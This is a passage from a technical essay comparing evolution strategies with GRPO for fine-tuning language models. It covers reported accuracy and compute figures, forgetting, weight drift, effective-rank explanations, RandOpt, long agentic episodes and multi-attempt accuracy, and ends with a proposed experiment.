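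In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) dropped the penalty and tuned both methods, trying three settings for evolution strategies and four learning rates for GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately on four tasks with 200 questions each. The last row is calculated from their settings.

| Task | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 updates | Evolution strategies, 300 updates |
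|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Responses per task | – | 32,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |

After 100 updates, evolution strategies were ahead of GRPO on every task except chemistry, using 19 times as many responses. After 300 updates they were ahead on all four, using 56 times as many. GRPO needs more computation per response because it uses backpropagation. If we count a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, GRPO uses about four units per response, one to generate it and three to learn from it. Assuming responses of equal length, evolution strategies therefore used about 5 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 updates and 14 times as much for 300. The training curves had levelled off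 for both methods, so more computation at the same settings might not have helped GRPO much. The accuracy figures therefore show where each method ended up, but not that the two are equally efficient.

*ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) criticised the use of only 200 training questions and instead used the standard training and test sets of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Average accuracy across its models was 75.97% for plain evolution strategies, 77.72% for PPO and 78.34% for GRPO.

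ESSAM, the paper's own method, reached 78.27%. It uses one set of copies to find a direction that raises the reward, then steps the opposite way, to a nearby point where the reward should be lower. It scores a second set of copies there and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This is meant to find weights whose neighbours also score well. On average, ESSAM needed a tenth of GRPO's GPU memory, which may matter more to a small laboratory than a difference of 0.07 points.

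### Forgetting

An update that changes every weight at random can damage abilities that the training task doesn't test. Abdi and colleagues tracked a model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while training it on Countdown. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best, whereas with GRPO the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 updates, the evolution-strategies model had moved about a thousand times as far from its original weights as the GRPO model.

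Hoy and colleagues trained a model on their four tasks one after another. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on an instruction-following test, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. A Llama model showed a clearer difference on Countdown, the first task. After training on the other three tasks, its Countdown accuracy had dropped from 37.4% to 20.3% with evolution strategies and risen from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. That comparison used one run per method.

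Nearly all of the movement is a random walk. If the reward didn't depend on the weights at all, the distance travelled after *T* updates of *d* weights would be about

α √(*Td*/*N*)

With α = 0.00075, 100 updates, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a total weight movement of 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after training on Countdown. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 and achieved about the same accuracy.

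### Thirty copies and four billion weights

Zhang, Clune and Stanley had needed 10,000 copies per update to get a 3.9% correlation with the true gradient, and their network had only 3.3 million weights. Hoy and colleagues derive a similar formula for a reward that slopes evenly. With perfectly measured rewards, the squared cosine between the update and the gradient is about

(*N* + 2) / (*d* + *N* + 1)

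With 30 copies and 4 billion weights, the cosine between the update and the gradient is 0.00009, so the update moves about 11,000 units sideways for every unit in the right direction. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports a ratio of 15,000 for its fine-tuning runs and finds that the gain per update stops growing at around 30 copies. By that measure the search is almost completely blind, but accuracy on Countdown still rises from 20.5% to 75.1%.

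The usual explanation is that very few of the sideways directions affect the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) introduced MeZO, a related method that fine-tunes language models with random perturbations and no backpropagation. In the worst case, such a method has to take steps *d* times shorter than gradient descent. The paper proves that the slowdown depends instead on the effective rank of the loss, provided that this rank is small near the current weights:

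effective rank = (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature)

The same ratio appears in Whitelam's estimate for mutation and selection. Suppose the loss has 100 directions with a curvature of 1 and 4 billion others with a curvature of 0.00000001. The curvatures add up to 140, so the effective rank is 140. Random movement in the 4 billion flat directions adds distance but hardly changes the loss.

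The search also needs a usable signal in the few directions that matter. If the reward depends on only 200 directions, we can set *d* to 200 in the formula above. This gives a cosine of about 0.37, counting only movement in those directions. Thirty copies are a reasonable sample for 200 dimensions, but far too few for 4 billion.

The scoring also avoids the sampling noise that makes small changes in a pass rate hard to detect. All the copies answer the same questions and choose their tokens without randomness, so any difference between their scores comes from the weights. The drawback is that the method optimises accuracy on a fixed set of questions, but on Countdown the gains carried over to puzzles outside that set.

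Sometimes even fewer copies are enough. With two copies, dividing by the standard deviation turns their scores into +1 and −1 whether they differ by one correct answer or fifty, so a chance difference causes a full-sized update. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) removed this division and improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with two copies, where the standard version got worse or collapsed. They don't claim that two copies are always enough.

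Several findings support a low effective dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning a pretrained model through a small number of adjustable values could work as well as adjusting all its weights. MeZO's developers cite work that needed fewer than 200 such values. They also found that training fewer weights did not speed MeZO up much, as we would expect if the number of weights isn't the obstacle. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) lists several studies of neural networks in which most curvatures are close to zero and a handful are large.

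This evidence is mostly indirect. Measuring the effective rank of a large language model's loss takes too much computation to be practical, so MeZO's proof assumes that the rank is low. Hoy and colleagues' measurements are more direct. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the distance the weights moved grew as if 96% of the dimensions were flat. They also mixed the weights of models trained with evolution strategies and with GRPO in various proportions, and the mixtures were about as accurate as the originals. Most of the 87 units of movement therefore did no harm to the trained tasks.

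The forgetting results show that a direction can be flat for Countdown but not for general knowledge. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats the accumulated drift as a cause of unstable training, and restricts the search to a small space built from directions that reduce the loss. The method works better with this restriction, which provides some of the information that a gradient contains.

### Guessing weights without any updates

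A more extreme experiment drops the repeated updates. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes RandOpt, which makes many copies of a pretrained model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, keeps the copies that score best on some practice questions, and combines their answers. The paper reports that good copies are easy to find, which suggests that many sets of weights close to the pretrained ones do well on particular tasks.

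*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) checked how many of the winning copies were just lucky. For each of 18 models, it tried 300 random perturbations at several noise levels, kept the 20 best on one set of GSM8K problems and tested them on a different set. For 12 models, some of the selected copies still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies did.

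Combining answers may also account for much of RandOpt's gain. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to each copy's output logits, which matched and sometimes exceeded RandOpt's gains. On strong models, taking a majority vote over several answers sampled from the original model worked as well as perturbing the weights. RandOpt is therefore weak evidence that useful weights are common around a pretrained model. This objection doesn't apply to evolution strategies, which produce a single model that needs no vote.

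### Long episodes

Evolution strategies might have an advantage when an agent takes many turns before it gets a score, because every extra action adds a noisy term to the REINFORCE update. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic ESOpt* that evolution strategies multiply the score by a single term, ε/σ, however many turns the episode has. The variance of the evolution strategies estimate should therefore not grow with the number of turns the way REINFORCE's does.

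The argument assumes that the final score depends only weakly on any one action, that the score functions of different actions are uncorrelated, and that both methods produce a similar spread of scores. It also describes how the noise grows, not how large it is. The average squared length of ε/σ is *d*/σ², which is enormous for a large model, so evolution strategies might start with much more noise. Zheng and colleagues note that the comparison isolates one source of difficulty. They found that rewards differed less between perturbed copies on harder settings, which weakens the signal even if the noise term stays the same. If success is so rare that every copy fails, all the rewards are equal and the update is zero, as in GRPO.

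The test of this prediction used Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 missing cells. The agent could fill at most one cell per turn and received a reward only for a complete solution. With the same amount of computation, evolution strategies and reinforcement learning were competitive with each other on puzzles with 5 or 10 missing cells. On those with 15, Agentic ESOpt beat the best GRPO run by 12.5 percentage points.

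The result agrees with the theory, but the test set had only 32 puzzles for each length, so 12.5 points is a difference of four puzzles. The reported spread comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the agents were trained again. Agentic ESOpt also refines the plain method by gradually reducing σ during training. Fifteen turns is a short episode compared with those of agents that work in a computer terminal for hours.

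### More than one attempt

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt, but that base models often caught up with the trained models when both had many attempts. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked whether evolution strategies have the same effect. All seven researchers, including Qiu, work at Cognizant AI Lab.

They trained six Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K using both reinforcement learning and evolution strategies. Evolution strategies typically caught up with reinforcement learning at about two attempts per problem and did better with more attempts. On the Qwen2.5 models, the original model eventually overtook the one trained with reinforcement learning, but not the one trained with evolution strategies at any number of attempts tested, up to 128.

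They also reported an advantage on harder mathematics for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This comparison is less informative than the one on GSM8K, because they compared their models with ones that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning and published, so both the method and the training settings differed.

Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method maximises. Policy gradient makes particular sampled responses more likely, while evolution strategies look for weights that still score well after a random change. The difference may also have a simpler cause. If the copies always choose their most probable token, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a copy's reward depends only on which token it ranks first. Once the right token ranks first, raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.99 doesn't increase that copy's reward, so there is less pressure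 to eliminate the alternatives. In either case, the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues measured can't be an unavoidable result of training on right-or-wrong marks.

### Two readings

Blind search may match policy gradient because pretraining leaves so little to find that even a blind search can find it. The results fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that policy gradient is little better than blind search. A small random change to a pretrained model's weights gives another competent model, rather than the useless network that a random change would give without pretraining. A few dozen of these competent models differ enough in useful ways to guide the next update.

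The Hyperscale experiments favour the second reading. Sarkar and colleagues made it practical to use very many copies by building each weight matrix's perturbation from smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the simplest version draws 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. They report results competitive with GRPO when fine-tuning pretrained models for reasoning. But they also trained a language model from scratch, using between 2 and 1,048,576 copies per update, and concluded that pretraining needs many copies per update.

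With the large populations, the new model's loss on test text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. The two networks had different designs, and the new one used only integers, so this result isn't evidence that evolution strategies are better for pretraining. The comparison with Qiu and colleagues' 30 copies doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either, because the networks, tasks and rewards all differed.

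The efficiency figures also count against the first reading. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, GRPO reached similar accuracy to the gradient-free method with a nineteenth of the responses and about a ninetieth of the movement. Qiu and colleagues found that GRPO needed more responses, but other researchers greatly improved on the GRPO runs used in that comparison. As with Recht's simulated robots, similar final accuracy on a task that both methods can learn is little evidence of how well either one searches.

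A better experiment would save one model at several stages of pretraining, including before the first step, and train each version with both methods on the same task. Both methods would get the same total computation, including tuning runs and backpropagation, and would be run with several random seeds. An untrained network would have to get the task right sometimes, or both methods would fail for lack of rewards. Image classification marked only right or wrong is a candidate, because random guessing among 1,000 categories succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

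The test should measure how many times more computation evolution strategies need than policy gradient to reach a given accuracy on new examples. If policy gradient is little better than blind search, this ratio should stay close to 1 at every stage of pretraining. If pretraining is what makes blind search work, the ratio should be modest for the fully pretrained model and much larger for the untrained one. Hoy and colleagues' figures suggest a ratio of around 5 for a pretrained model, but they come from one model and four tasks, and neither method was set up to reach its accuracy with as little computation as possible.
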